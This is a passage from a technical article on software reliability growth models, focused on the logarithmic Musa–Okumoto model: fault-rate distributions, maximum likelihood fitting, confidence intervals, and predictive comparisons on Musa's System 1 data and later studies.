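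*Top, must-read paper on software fault analysis* (Shape of Code, 2018) counts three replications of the original experiment, including this one, and notes that replication is rare in software engineering. *An experiment in software reliability* found a similar result in radar-tracking programs, where individual faults had significantly different rates and the logarithm of the failure rate followed an approximately straight line. The evidence for the pattern is therefore better than usual for this field. However, Nagel and her colleagues studied programs that one person had written to a fixed specification, and large systems written by many people may behave differently.

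The individual fault rates in these experiments roughly followed a geometric sequence, in which each rate is a fixed fraction d of the one before:

r1, r1 d, r1 d², r1 d³, …

If testers found the faults exactly in this order, the failure intensity left after n repairs would be r1 d^n/(1 − d), and every repair would multiply it by d. In practice testers find faults only roughly in order, so the decline is only roughly geometric. A geometric sequence also puts the same number of faults, (ln 10)/ln(1/d), in every tenfold range of rates. Miller's density does the same at low rates, with (ln 10)/θ faults in each range, so the two agree there if d = e^(−θ). They differ mainly at high rates, where the geometric sequence stops at r1 and Miller's density falls off gradually. Miller concluded from this that the Musa–Okumoto model would often work well.

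He also reported that G. E. Migneault, at NASA's Langley Research Center, had successfully used geometric rates to predict the appearance of faults that nobody had yet seen. But Migneault had also found faults that interacted, so that a program with two faults failed at a higher rate than the sum of their separate rates. Miller's derivation assumes that this doesn't happen.

Wagner and Fischer report that Siemens found geometric sequences in several older software projects of its communication networks department, with values of d between 0.92 and 0.96. These correspond to θ values of 0.083 and 0.041, or between 28 and 56 faults in each tenfold range.

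Wagner and Fischer built a prediction model on this sequence and compared it with four others, including Musa's basic model and Musa–Okumoto. They used three sets of system-test data from a US Department of Defense archive and two sets from Siemens field trials, one of telecommunications software and one of a web application. For each project they fitted the models to the early failures, predicted the final number of failures and calculated the relative error. They single out their own model, a finite Poisson model and one by Littlewood and Verrall for accuracy, but not Musa–Okumoto. On one Siemens project, though, the Littlewood–Verrall prediction was about seven times the true number, and they left that result out of the combined comparison. Their own model was the most consistent across projects, although at least one other model beat it on each project.

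The comparison doesn't show that Musa–Okumoto has the wrong mix of faults, since its mix of rare faults is almost the same as theirs. The difference in accuracy could come from the frequent faults or from the method of fitting. Wagner and Fischer fitted their own model by least squares and used a software package for the others. Five data sets are also too few to separate these explanations. (They list equally likely faults among the assumptions of Musa–Okumoto, which is the assumption that Musa and Okumoto had dropped.)

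IBM's experience suggests a different mix. In 1984, Edward Adams published a study of whether customers should install repairs for faults that had not yet troubled them. Such repairs prevent failures but sometimes introduce new faults. He modelled customers' problems as random events whose rates varied from fault to fault, and found that most of the benefit came from repairing a fairly small number of high-rate faults that turn up early in a product's life. Once a product had seen hundreds of months of use, a typical customer was better off leaving most newly discovered faults unrepaired until they caused trouble.

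Adams's results fit any model with strongly unequal faults. But he also reported that his colleague R. W. Phillips had found the number of faults at each rate to be proportional to an inverse power of the rate, which is harder to reconcile with a logarithm. In Miller's family this corresponds to a shape parameter a between −1 and 0. With a = −0.3, for example, each tenfold range of rates would contain twice as many faults as the range above it, whereas in the logarithmic model the number stays the same. The expected number of failures would then grow as τ^0.3, doubling with each tenfold increase in running time. For such software, the logarithmic model would eventually be too optimistic, even though it assumes infinitely many faults.

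The measurements leave little doubt that fault rates are unequal, and they provide a plausible mechanism for the logarithm in some kinds of software. Nobody has found a reason why fault rates must follow the pattern that produces a logarithm, so the critics are right that it is not a law. Miller thought different types of software might have different patterns, which engineers could learn from controlled experiments and field data.

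### What one debugging history can show

Most projects produce only one debugging history, which may not reveal whether the number of faults is finite. The example program has infinitely many faults, but removing those with rates below 0.000001 per hour would leave a second version with finitely many. Over the first 1,000 hours, the removed faults would have caused 0.05 failures on average, so the probability that they would have caused none is e^(−0.05), or 95 per cent. If both versions receive the same inputs, there is therefore a 95 per cent chance that they will produce exactly the same failures at the same times.

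No statistical test can reliably distinguish the finite version from the infinite one on that evidence. A test that rejects the finite version 5 per cent of the time when it is true will reject it at most about 10 per cent of the time when the number of faults is infinite. In practice, the team would also have to estimate λ0 and θ from the same failures, which makes the two versions even harder to tell apart.

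A similar problem arises even if the total number of faults is assumed to be finite. Jelinski and Moranda's model has a fixed number of faults, while in Goel and Okumoto's the number is a Poisson count. Miller showed that no test on a single failure history can tell the two models apart if their parameters are unknown. Given the number of failures observed, the failure times have the same distribution in both models. The models differ only in how the number of faults would vary if the program were created many times, which the team can't observe because it has created the program only once.

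The choice still matters for prediction. Miller (1991), in *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability*, reprints simulations he ran with Ariela Sofer. They took 16 Poisson processes, each with an average of 40 failures in the first 100 time units, and simulated each 400 times. They then fitted exponential, logarithmic and power curves to the first 100 units and predicted how many failures would follow in the next 25. An exponential curve levels off, as in the basic model, while the other two grow without limit. The table gives the average predictions for two of the processes.

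| Process that generated the failures | True expected number | Exponential fit | Logarithmic fit | Power fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 3.16 | 1.64 | 3.29 | 5.27 |
| Exponential | 1.47 | 1.51 | 3.62 | 5.63 |

Fitting the right curve gives a good average prediction, but fitting the wrong one can halve or double that average. Miller and Sofer also tried using whichever curve best fitted each history, which brought the averages to 2.89 and 1.91, much closer to the true values. The typical error in a single prediction was still 47 per cent for the logarithmic process and 82 per cent for the exponential one.

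Miller and Sofer wanted a method that didn't depend on choosing a formula. In Miller's theory, the failure intensity must fall over time, the fall must slow down, the slowing must become weaker, and so on through all the higher derivatives. Mathematicians call such a function completely monotone. Almost any function of this kind can arise from some mix of faults, so the theory gives no reason to prefer a logarithm. Miller and Sofer smoothed the observed failures into a curve that met the first few of these conditions, then calculated the highest and lowest ways of continuing it. The two continuations often coincided, but both were calculated as if the smoothed past were exact. For each of the 16 processes, the range between them contained the true expected number in at most 40 per cent of the simulated histories.

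Estimating how many faults remain is no easier near the end of debugging. In another paper from the same collection, Miller and Peter Keiller fitted six families of curves to the failure records of 20 programs. They warn that reliability growth models are not refined enough to distinguish a program with one fault left from a program with none.

A longer history can rule out particular mixes of faults. If the example program has run for 1,000 hours, the logarithmic model predicts about 35 more failures in the next 1,000. If the program has only the 236 faults with rates above 0.001 per hour, it should fail about 8 more times over the same period. A team can safely reject the 236-fault mix if it sees 35 failures, or the logarithmic curve with these parameters if it sees 8. But if the mix includes faults with rates down to 0.00001 per hour, its prediction differs from the logarithmic one by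 only half a failure, and the team would have to run the program for about 100,000 hours to detect the cutoff.

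## Estimating the two parameters from failure times

Engineers estimate λ0 and θ from the execution time of each failure, measured from the start of observation, and the execution time T at which observation ended. T matters because running without failure is also evidence. A program that failed seven times in its first 100 hours and then ran to 1,000 hours without another failure is probably in better condition than one with the same early failures whose testers stopped at 100 hours. RDocumentation's *musa.okumoto* describes an R function that takes only the times between failures, so its user cannot enter any failure-free running after the last one.

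Many teams record only how many failures occurred in each week or test session. These counts are enough to estimate the two parameters if the team also knows how long the program ran in each interval.

### The likelihood

The algebra is simpler in Lyu's notation, with β0 = 1/θ and β1 = λ0θ. The model is then

μ(τ) = β0 ln(1 + β1τ)

λ(τ) = β0β1/(1 + β1τ)

The usual method is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameter values that make the observed history most probable. Each failure contributes the intensity at the moment it occurred, and the stretches without failures together contribute e^(−μ(T)). The likelihood of failures at times t1, t2, …, tn is therefore the product

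λ(t1) λ(t2) … λ(tn) e^(−μ(T))

and its logarithm is

ln L = n ln β0 + n ln β1 − Σ ln(1 + β1ti) − β0 ln(1 + β1T)

where the sum runs over all n failures. At the maximum, the slope with respect to each parameter is zero. For β0 this means n/β0 = ln(1 + β1T), so

β0 = n/ln(1 + β1T)

Jean (1998), in *Inference in nonhomogeneous Poisson process models, with applications to software reliability*, derives the corresponding result for a whole family of models. It forces the fitted curve through the observed total, since μ(T) = n. The only thing left to estimate is how steeply the failures thin out before T, which depends on β1. Its slope condition is

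n/β1 − Σ ti/(1 + β1ti) − β0T/(1 + β1T) = 0

Multiplying by β1 and substituting for β0 gives one equation in one unknown:

Σ 1/(1 + β1ti) = nβ1T / [(1 + β1T) ln(1 + β1T)]

No formula gives β1 directly, so a computer has to search for it. When Stanko (1991) applied the model to US Air Force test data in *A Standardized Software Reliability Measurement Methodology*, he used Newton's method, which follows the slope of a function towards its zero. He started from β1 = 1/T because Musa and his co-authors had found that this almost always worked. Newton's method can fail from a bad starting point, but Knafl and Morgan (1996), in *Solving ML equations for 2-parameter Poisson-process models for ungrouped software-failure data*, give limits between which the solution must lie. A program can then find the solution by repeatedly halving that interval and keeping the half that contains it.

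For counts per interval, the expected number of failures in each interval replaces the intensity at each failure:

ln L = Σ nk ln[μ(τk) − μ(τk−1)] − μ(T) + constant

Here nk is the number of failures between τk−1 and τk. The formula for β0 stays the same. *Solving maximum likelihood equations for two-parameter software reliability models using grouped data* (Knafl, 1992) reduces this case to a single equation as well.

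### When the fit shows no improvement

The equation for β1 always has the solution β1 = 0, where both sides equal n. This solution corresponds to θ = 0 and a constant failure rate of n/T, so a search that ends there has found no improvement.

Whether there is a better solution usually depends on the average failure time, t̄. When β1 is small, the log-likelihood, with β0 at its best value, is approximately

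constant + nβ1(T/2 − t̄)

If t̄ is less than T/2, the likelihood rises as β1 increases from zero but must eventually fall, so it has a maximum at some positive β1. If t̄ is greater than T/2, the likelihood falls from the start and the fit normally reduces to a constant rate. The threshold is T/2 because a program with a constant rate fails at times that average about T/2, while an improving program has most of its failures early. The same rule applies to counts per interval, with each failure placed at the middle of its interval.

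Jean claims that a positive solution exists only if t̄ is below T/2. Her proof assumes that two curves that both bend upwards can cross at most once, which isn't true in general. Suppose a program fails nine times around the first hour of a 100-hour test and eleven times around the 92nd. The average failure time is about 51 hours, which is above T/2, yet this history is over 100 times as probable under a steep curve with β1 = 0.5 as under a constant rate. The rule is still a good practical check, because the logarithmic model describes such a history badly.

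The basic execution time model has the same condition, and real data can violate it. Jean fitted that model to the first 22 of 278 failures of a word-processing system. The failure rate was rising at that stage, and the estimated total number of failures was −6, compared with 402 when the model was fitted to the full record.

Chance can have the same effect in a short test. Jean simulated the basic model with a failure intensity that halved during testing. When the expected number of failures was 7.5, 29 per cent of the histories gave no usable estimate, compared with 2 per cent when it was 100. Her percentages for the logarithmic model were comparable. The fit can also show improvement in a program that isn't improving. If testing of such a program stops at a fixed time T, its average failure time is as likely to be below T/2 as above it, so the fit will show improvement about half the time.

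### Seven failures

A test record published in the dispute over whether software can have infinitely many faults lists seven failure times: 56, 224, 560, 1,400, 2,072, 2,240 and 4,424. If these are in hours and observation ends at the last failure, T is 4,424 hours. The average failure time is 1,568 hours, which is below T/2 (2,212 hours), so a positive estimate exists.

At β1 = 0.001 the left side of the equation is 3.64 and the right side is 3.38. At β1 = 0.01 they are 1.28 and 1.80, so the solution lies in between. Both sides are about 2.63 at β1 = 0.00233, and then

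β0 = 7/ln(1 + 0.00233 × 4,424) = 2.89

This gives θ = 0.35 and λ0 = 0.0067 failures per hour. Each expected failure reduces the intensity by about 29 per cent.

Other values of β1 fit almost as well. Each row of the table uses the best β0 for its β1, and the average wait is 1/λ.

| β1 (per hour) | θ | Average wait at the start (hours) | Average wait at 4,424 hours | Expected failures in the next 4,424 hours | Likelihood relative to the best fit |
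|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no improvement) | 0 | 632 | 632 | 7.0 | 28% |
| 0.0005 | 0.17 | 333 | 1,071 | 3.1 | 71% |
| 0.00233 | 0.35 | 149 | 1,682 | 1.9 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 54 | 2,464 | 1.3 | 68% |
| 0.05 | 0.77 | 15 | 3,430 | 0.9 | 21% |

Between the second and fourth rows, β1 increases twentyfold, but the likelihood never falls below 68 per cent of its maximum. The initial intensity is especially uncertain because only the first few failures provide much information about it.

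Seven failures are also too few to show which curve the program follows. The basic model, fitted to the same times, gives a total of 8.3 expected failures, so only 1.3 are still to come, however long the program runs. The logarithmic model predicts 1.9 in the next 4,424 hours and more after that. But the observed failure times are only about 1.4 times as probable under the logarithmic model as under the basic model, which is too small a difference to choose between them.

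The failure times may also be rough. All seven are multiples of 56, so someone probably converted them from a coarser record, such as a count of weeks or test sessions.

### Confidence intervals

The curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak can give a confidence interval. A sharp peak gives a small standard error, and the 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Stanko calculated an interval for β1 this way, then calculated the other parameters at its two ends. For the seven failures, the interval runs from −0.005 to 0.010. A negative β1 would mean a rising failure rate, which the model doesn't allow. The interval includes negative values because the method assumes that the log-likelihood is shaped like a parabola, which isn't true with so few failures.

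A better method is to keep every value whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. This gives intervals of 0 to about 0.076 for β1 and 0 to about 1.2 for θ. Each failure may therefore reduce the failure intensity by anywhere from 0 to 70 per cent.

This interval includes the value for no improvement, but its 95 per cent level is an approximation that relies on large samples. With so few failures, it is better to test for a constant rate directly. If the rate were constant and observation ended at the seventh failure, each of the first six failures would be equally likely to occur at any time in the 4,424 hours. Their average time is 1,092 hours, and the probability of an average that low would be only 1.5 per cent. The program probably did improve, but the data are too few to estimate how fast with much precision.

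Jean shows that the choice of parameters also affects how well the curvature method works. She mapped the pairs of parameter values that fit the data equally well. For the basic model and a system with 86 failures, these pairs formed a banana shape instead of the ellipse that the method assumes. Replacing the total number of failures with the initial failure intensity as a parameter brought the shape noticeably closer to an ellipse.

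More failures make the estimates more precise, especially if they cover a large fall in intensity. In the earlier example, with λ0 = 10 and θ = 0.02, a typical 95 per cent interval for θ would run from about 0.008 to 0.048 after 10 hours and about 55 failures. After 100 hours and about 152 failures, it would run from about 0.016 to 0.026. Even with many failures, uncertainty about the current intensity can affect a release date. With 98 failures, Musa and Ackerman could place their system's current failure intensity only between 0.47 and 1.47 per hour of ordinary use, even assuming that the basic model was correct.

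### Checking for a straight line

Confidence intervals depend on the model being right, so a graph is a useful check. If the program follows the logarithmic model, a plot of the logarithm of failure intensity against the cumulative number of failures should be a straight line with slope −θ. Under the basic model, the plot curves downwards.

Engineers can estimate the failure intensity by splitting the failures into groups and dividing the number in each group by the time over which they occurred. With ten failures in a group, the standard error is roughly a third of the estimate. A graph of these estimates can therefore show a strong bend in a long failure history, but not a slight bend in a short one.

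The first three of the seven failures took 560 hours, the next three took another 1,680, and the last took a further 2,184. The corresponding rates are 5.4, 1.8 and 0.46 failures per thousand hours. The points bend downwards, as in the basic model, even though the logarithmic model has a slightly higher likelihood. But the bend depends on the last point, which comes from a single wait, and a single wait can easily be a third of the average or twice the average.

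### Adding expert opinion

When a team has observed few failures, it can draw on what other projects have found. *A Bayesian analysis of the logarithmic-Poisson execution time model* (Campodónico and Singpurwalla, 1994) provides a way to do this. The analyst starts with a probability distribution for the parameters, multiplies it by the likelihood of the observed failures, and rescales the result so that its probabilities add up to 1. The rescaled distribution shows how plausible each pair of values is after the test. Averaging over it gives a prediction that allows for uncertainty in the parameters.

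Campodónico and Singpurwalla treat an expert's opinion as data with its own likelihood. The opinion may come from a person who knows software testing or from the published experience of other researchers. This lets the analyst give less weight to an unreliable expert or correct for one who is usually too optimistic. The calculations required a lot of computing for 1994, but Campodónico and Singpurwalla wrote a program to do them on a personal computer and demonstrated the method on real test data.

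With few failures, the starting opinion has a large influence on the result. Suppose someone considers the three middle rows of the table equally plausible before the test and rules out all other values. After the seven failures, the best-fitting row has a probability of 42 per cent, and each of the other two still has nearly 30 per cent. A starting opinion that strongly favoured θ = 0.17 would have given different probabilities. Anyone who reports a Bayesian estimate from so few failures should therefore also report the starting opinion.

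### Wrong clocks and changing tests

Fitting the model to calendar time can hide real improvement. Suppose testers run the earlier example program for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours in six successive weeks, as more people join the test. The failure intensity falls from 10 per hour to 0.74, but the expected number of failures per week rises from 9 to 14, 20, 26, 29 and 32. If the team fits the model in weeks, the average failure time is later than the midpoint of the test period, and the fitted model has a constant failure rate.

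Assumptions about running time can change the shape of the failure curve, as Stanko found with Air Force data. None of his 17 data sets included test durations, and he found enough additional information for only five. One set contained 450 failures of a weapon-system trainer. He first assumed that each test lasted six hours and that tests took place only on days with a recorded failure. The cumulative failure count then rose in a nearly straight line, as if the software weren't improving. He later learned that tests lasted 16 hours and assumed that they ran five days a week. With these changes, the same failures produced a curve that flattened.

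Stanko's first assumption left out the days without failures. Those days become more common as a program improves, so omitting them removes the evidence of improvement. For an aircraft system with 47 failures, he knew the total flying time but not how much of it occurred in each month. He assigned nearly the same hours to every month, which in effect put the analysis back on calendar time.

Changing the operational profile midway through testing also distorts the estimates, even if the team measures execution time perfectly. Suppose the team tests one feature for 10 hours and then tests another, with its own faults, for 10 more. Each feature starts at 10 failures per hour and has θ = 0.02. The intensity falls to 3.33 during the first 10 hours, jumps back to 10 at the switch and falls to 3.33 again. A single curve fitted to all 20 hours gives a θ of about 0.005, so the team would expect to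 need about 138 failures to halve the intensity, when it needs only 35. The fit also overestimates the current intensity, giving about 4.2 failures per hour instead of 3.33.

If the team knows when it switched, it can fit the two features separately. Each fit should then give a θ close to 0.02, but with a wide confidence interval because it uses only about 55 failures.

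## How well the model fits Musa's project data and later software

In 1979 Musa published *Software Reliability Data*, a collection of failure histories from 16 projects of the 1970s. The systems included real-time command and control, word processing and operating systems, and each history contains between 36 and 831 failures. Researchers have tested reliability models on these histories ever since.

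### Musa's failure records

For each failure, the collection gives the seconds of processor time since the previous one and the day it happened. Musa and Ackerman describe getting the seconds from a hardware analyser on a small system, and from a count of commands and their average processor time on a larger one.

The most commonly used failure history is that of System 1, a command and control program of about 21,700 instructions. It failed 136 times in 24.6 hours of processor time. The first four failure intervals were 3, 30, 113 and 81 seconds, and the last four were 5,485, 1,160, 1,864 and 4,116 seconds. Three of the intervals are zero seconds, so either one event produced two failures, which the Poisson assumption rules out, or the clock was too coarse to separate them.

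Musa and Ackerman's example of a system with 98 failures in 11.03 hours uses the first 98 failures of System 1. Both records begin with waits of 3, 30, 113 and 81 seconds, and System 1's 98th failure came after 39,715 seconds, which is 11.03 hours. Anyone can therefore check Musa and Ackerman's forecast against System 1's other 38 failures.

### Fitting the whole of System 1

A model can fit past failures well and still predict badly, so fit and prediction need separate tests. When fitted to all 136 failures by maximum likelihood, the logarithmic model has an initial failure intensity of 39 per hour and a θ of 0.023, which means the intensity halves every 30 expected failures. The basic execution time model has an initial intensity of 17.6 per hour and a total of 143 expected failures.

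The table splits the history into groups of 20 failures, except the last group, which has 16. It compares the failure rate in each group with the intensity that each of the two fitted models gives at the middle of the group.

| Failures | Observed failures per hour | Logarithmic model | Basic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 36 | 31 | 16 |
| 21–40 | 16 | 20 | 14 |
| 41–60 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| 61–80 | 9.0 | 7.7 | 9.0 |
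| 81–100 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| 101–120 | 5.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 121–136 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

Most of the logarithmic model's misses could be chance, because a rate estimated from 20 failures has a standard error of about 22 per cent. The basic model's miss in the first row is too large for that. Its intensity has to fall in a straight line as failures accumulate, and a line that starts at 36 and drops to 16 after 20 failures would reach zero well before 130. The full list of failure times is roughly a thousand times as probable under the logarithmic model as under the basic one. The record of seven failures was too short to distinguish the two models.

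### Predicting the rest of System 1

To test a model's predictions, one fits it to the failures up to some moment and predicts the total at the end of the record. The *relative error* is the predicted total minus the true total, divided by the true total. Repeating the calculation at several moments shows whether the model predicts better early or late in testing. For System 1, where the true total was 136, the calculation gives these results.

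| Failures used | Hours run by then | Basic: predicted total | Basic: error | Logarithmic: predicted total | Logarithmic: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 1.4 | 49 | −64% | 88 | −35% |
| 50 | 2.8 | 61 | −55% | 103 | −24% |
| 68 | 4.2 | 92 | −33% | 133 | −2% |
| 98 | 11.0 | 105 | −23% | 126 | −7% |

Both models predict too few failures every time, but the logarithmic model is closer, especially in the first half of the record. The accuracy of the prediction from 68 failures is partly luck, since the same model did slightly worse with data from 30 more failures.

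Measuring error against the total number of failures also makes late predictions look better than they are, because most of the failures have already happened by then. After 98 failures, the logarithmic model predicted 28 more and the basic model predicted 7, but 38 occurred. The logarithmic model's prediction of the remaining failures was about a quarter too low, and the basic model's was about four-fifths too low.

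Musa and Ackerman used the basic model for their example, though the program they describe could fit either model. They wrote that a manager could be 95 per cent certain of reaching the release objective within another 10.2 hours of testing, with no more than 14 new failures. System 1 passed their upper limit of 115 total failures in less than four hours, and it failed 34 more times over the full 10.2 hours. Over the last ten failures in the record, it was still failing about 1.4 times per hour of testing. With their conversion factor of two, that is about 0.7 failures per hour of ordinary use, compared with their objective of 0.05.

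Their confidence limits assumed that the basic model was right. A manager who had followed the method in the magazine article would have been badly misled, although the example was only an illustration and nobody released System 1 because of it.

System 1 can't count as an independent test of the logarithmic model, because Musa had its failure times years before he and Okumoto chose the formula. The same problem affects their own evaluation. In the 1984 paper, Musa and Okumoto claimed that their model predicted failures as well as or better than existing models, and that none of the models that came close was as simple. The textbook that Musa, Anthony Iannino and Okumoto published in 1987 extended the comparison to whole families of models. According to Ullah, Morisio and Vetrò (2013), in *A Comparative Analysis of Software Reliability Growth Models using defects data*, the book found that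 the geometric family predicted better than the others. (They explain "geometric" as a reference to the hypergeometric distribution, which is a mistake. It is the name of the family in Musa and Okumoto's classification to which the logarithmic model belongs.)

These results persuaded practitioners. When Stanko looked for a model for US Air Force testing, he judged the candidates on seven criteria, including predictive validity, and selected the basic and logarithmic models. But a model's inventors are not the best people to test it, particularly on data they knew while inventing it.

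### Checking predictions one failure at a time

Bev Littlewood's group at City University in London developed more thorough tests. In *Analysis of predictive quality of software reliability models* (1986), his student Abdel-Ghaly argued that a prediction depends on the model, the method of estimating its parameters, and the procedure that turns the estimates into statements about future failures. A mistake in any of these can ruin the prediction. Even simple reliability models are too complicated for standard tests of fit, so he proposed judging the predictions directly.

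One of his tools is the *u-plot*. Before each failure, the analyst fits the model to all earlier failures and uses it to predict the probability distribution of the waiting time. Once the failure occurs, u is the predicted probability of a wait that long or shorter. For example, System 1 ran for 865 seconds between its 98th and 99th failures, which gives a u of 0.33 under the basic model and 0.52 under the logarithmic model.

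Judging the predictions takes a long series of u values, because a single value is almost no evidence. If the predictions are right, a tenth of the values should fall below 0.1, half below 0.5, and so on. The u-plot graphs the actual proportions, and with perfect predictions it would follow the diagonal. Too many low values put the graph above the diagonal, which means failures have been arriving sooner than predicted and the model is too optimistic. The graph's greatest distance from the diagonal measures how far wrong the predictions are.

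A model that is too optimistic early in testing and too pessimistic later can still produce a good u-plot, because the errors cancel. Abdel-Ghaly therefore added the y-plot, which shows whether the values of u drift over time. He also used measures of variability, since a model whose predictions change sharply after every failure is hard to use even if it is right on average.

He compares two models directly using the *prequential likelihood ratio*. Each model's prediction assigns a probability density to the wait that actually occurred. For the 865-second wait, the logarithmic model's density is 1.33 times the basic model's. Multiplying such ratios over many successive failures shows which model has been predicting better. Unlike the likelihood of a fitted curve, this measure uses only predictions made before each failure was used to fit the model.

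In his thesis, Abdel-Ghaly applied ten models to 18 series of failure times, nine of them from Musa's collection, and versions of most of those models to 11 series of failure counts. No model did well on every series, and he concluded that none could be trusted to be useful everywhere. The logarithmic Poisson model was not among the ten, though two close relatives were. These were the basic model's curve, as a Poisson version of Jelinski and Moranda's model, and Duane's power law, which is also an infinite-failure model. People who cite the thesis against Musa and Okumoto therefore overstate what he tested.

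Ullah and colleagues describe a related study in which Abdel-Ghaly, P. Y. Chan and Littlewood compared ten models by five methods. Which model ranked as the best predictor depended on the method used.

Four years after the thesis, Brocklehurst, Chan and colleagues (1990), in *Recalibrating software reliability models*, repeated that no growth model gives accurate predictions in all circumstances. They proposed using the u-plot to correct the predictions. For example, if a model has often given a 30 per cent chance of a failure within some period, and failures occurred in 45 per cent of those cases, the analyst reads the model's next 30 per cent as 45 per cent. The correction doesn't depend on the model's formula, so it can improve any model whose errors are reasonably consistent. It can't help much at the start of testing, when there is no record of past errors and when System 1's predictions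 were worst.

These methods cover only the next failure or the next few, while a manager planning a release usually needs predictions for weeks or months. A model can be good at one and poor at the other. When the analyst refits the model after every failure, even a wrong curve stays fairly accurate over such a short range.

Littlewood still recommended both tools in *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, a mailing-list discussion from February 2025. After looking at plots of successive predictions in a handbook chapter he had recommended, another participant suggested that fault discovery in the plotted program had not yet stabilized enough for any prediction to be accurate.

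### Software outside Musa's collection

*Using Software Reliability Models to Predict Field Failure Rates* (1988) describes how AT&T applied the model to much larger programs, in electronic telephone exchanges with several million lines of code, during their early use by customers. Telephone exchanges suit the model in some ways. They run continuously, so calendar time is roughly proportional to running time, and many identical copies together provide a lot of operating experience. But the work came from the company where Musa and Okumoto had developed the model, and applying a model to a system is a weaker test than comparing it with other models.

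Malaiya, Karunanithi and Verma (1992), in *Predictability of software-reliability models*, made that comparison with data from large and small projects with different initial fault densities. They scored each model on two measures. *Average error* measures how far a model's predictions are from the truth over the whole of testing, and *average bias* measures whether they tend to be too high or too low. A model that predicts 20 per cent too many failures at one point and 20 per cent too few at another has an average error of 20 per cent and an average bias of zero. For the four System 1 predictions above, the average error is 17 per cent with the logarithmic model and 44 per cent with the basic model. Since every prediction was too low, each model's average bias is as large as its average error.

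Malaiya and colleagues found that the logarithmic model predicted well in most data sets, which is the best result it has had from researchers with no stake in it. They recommended an inverse polynomial model as the next choice. The delayed S-shaped model, in which failures start slowly, speed up and then tail off, fitted some of the data well but generally predicted poorly, so a good fit to past data is not enough reason to choose a model. The researchers also concluded from a statistical analysis that the models differ appreciably in their ability to predict.

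### Ullah's fifty data sets

Ullah and colleagues ran the widest comparison, using 50 data sets. They searched about 2,100 papers and found 19 with usable failure data, covering 38 projects, then added 12 releases of two open-source projects from the Apache Software Foundation. Of the 50 data sets, 22 come from system testing and 10 from customer use of industrial software, and 18 come from open-source projects.

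They fitted eight models by least squares, which means minimising the squared distances between the curve and the cumulative failure counts. They used three measures:

- R² is one minus the squared errors of the curve divided by the squared errors of a flat line at the average count. A perfect fit has an R² of 1, and they called anything above 0.9 good.
- Theil's statistic measures the typical gap between predicted and actual counts over a period, as a percentage of the counts. They called a prediction accurate if it was below 10 per cent.
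- The predicted relative error looks only at the last point. It is the gap between the predicted and actual counts there, divided by the predicted count, and they accepted anything within 10 per cent either way.

R² is a lenient measure for this kind of data because both the fitted curve and the cumulative failure count can only rise. If failures accumulate as the square root of running time, a straight line fitted to the counts has an R² of 0.96, even though a straight line would mean that the software isn't improving at all.

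In their most practical test, they fitted each model to the first two-thirds of each data set and predicted the last third. In the table, the first number in each pair counts the data sets a model fitted well and predicted accurately over the period. The second counts those it fitted well and predicted accurately at the end. The last column shows how many data sets the model could fit at all.

| Model | System test (22) | Customer use (10) | Open source (18) | Fitted at all (50) |
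|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musa–Okumoto | 13, 12 | 7, 5 | 4, 1 | 50 |
| Inflection S-shaped | 15, 10 | 6, 4 | 7, 7 | 49 |
| Goel–Okumoto | 7, 6 | 6, 3 | 5, 6 | 47 |
| Delayed S-shaped | 6, 3 | 1, 2 | 8, 1 | 45 |
| Logistic | 7, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 44 |
| Yamada exponential | 3, 4 | 2, 1 | 5, 6 | 41 |
| Gompertz | 6, 3 | 2, 2 | 8, 8 | 33 |
| Generalised Goel | 2, 1 | 1, 0 | 4, 2 | 27 |

With two-thirds of each failure history known, Goel–Okumoto, which has the basic model's curve, predicted the final failure count to within 10 per cent on 9 of the 32 industrial data sets. Musa–Okumoto did so on 17, which is still only just over half. Its better performance agrees with the System 1 results and with the findings of Malaiya and colleagues. The 10 per cent tolerance applies to the total count, so if the last third of the data contains a third of the failures, a prediction can pass while being wrong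 by about 30 per cent about the failures still to come.

The inflection S-shaped model performed similarly to Musa–Okumoto. It was accurate over the period for 21 of the industrial data sets, against 20 for Musa–Okumoto, and got the final count right for 14. Across all 50 data sets, it was accurate over the period for 28, against 24 for Musa–Okumoto, and got the final count right for 21, against 18. It has a third parameter, which lets it follow a slow start.

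On open-source software, the Musa–Okumoto model correctly predicted the final number of failures for only one data set in 18, and it generally predicted too many. Ullah and colleagues suggest that users and reviewers respond slowly to a new release, which would give the curve an S shape. They also point out that the open-source data don't separate testing from customer use.

The model probably fits the Apache releases poorly in large part because the data use calendar time. They record the date each bug report was opened, but not how much anyone ran the software. People stop reporting bugs in a release when they move on to the next one, even if the old one still has faults. Reports per month then fall towards zero and the total levels off, which favours a model with a finite total. Musa and Okumoto wrote their model for execution time, so the poor result reflects the use of bug-tracker data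 more than how faults behave in running software. A team that has only a bug tracker still shouldn't rely on this model.

Even the best models did badly on open-source software. In Ullah and colleagues' own table, neither the Gompertz nor the inflection S-shaped model succeeded on more than 8 of the 18 open-source data sets, although they write that both predict well for all of them. The earlier open-source studies they cite also conflict. A Weibull curve was the best model in a study of three products and the worst in a study of five projects.

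### A benchmark from 2026

Failure intensity can also be estimated without assuming a formula for it. In *A Note on Kernel Regression with Several Bandwidth Selection Methods*, Okamura (2026) spread each past failure into a smooth bump and added up the bumps to estimate the intensity. He then extended the estimate forwards a step at a time, using each prediction as an input to the next. The width of the bumps, or bandwidth, has a large effect on the estimate because narrow bumps follow every random cluster of failures, while wide ones blur real changes.

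Okamura compared the kernel method with 11 classical Poisson models. For each data set, he fitted all 11 to the same past failures and kept the one with the lowest Akaike information criterion, a score that is lower for models with a higher likelihood and fewer parameters. On the full System 1 record, the logarithmic model's score is 14 lower than the basic model's, so this rule would choose the logarithmic model of those two. Okamura used three classical data sets and three sets of bug reports from GitHub, and made predictions early, midway and late in each. The kernel method had the smaller average error in 8 of the 18 comparisons, and the best-fitting classical model had the smaller error in the other 10.

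A split of 8 to 10 is too close to favor either. The result is also weak evidence about the logarithmic model, because Okamura scored whichever model won the selection, and the logarithmic model may not have been a candidate. SRATS, a software package that Okamura wrote with Tadashi Dohi, also contains 11 Poisson models, all with a finite expected total. If those were the 11 he used, he left the logarithmic model out.

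### Whether the data can rank the models

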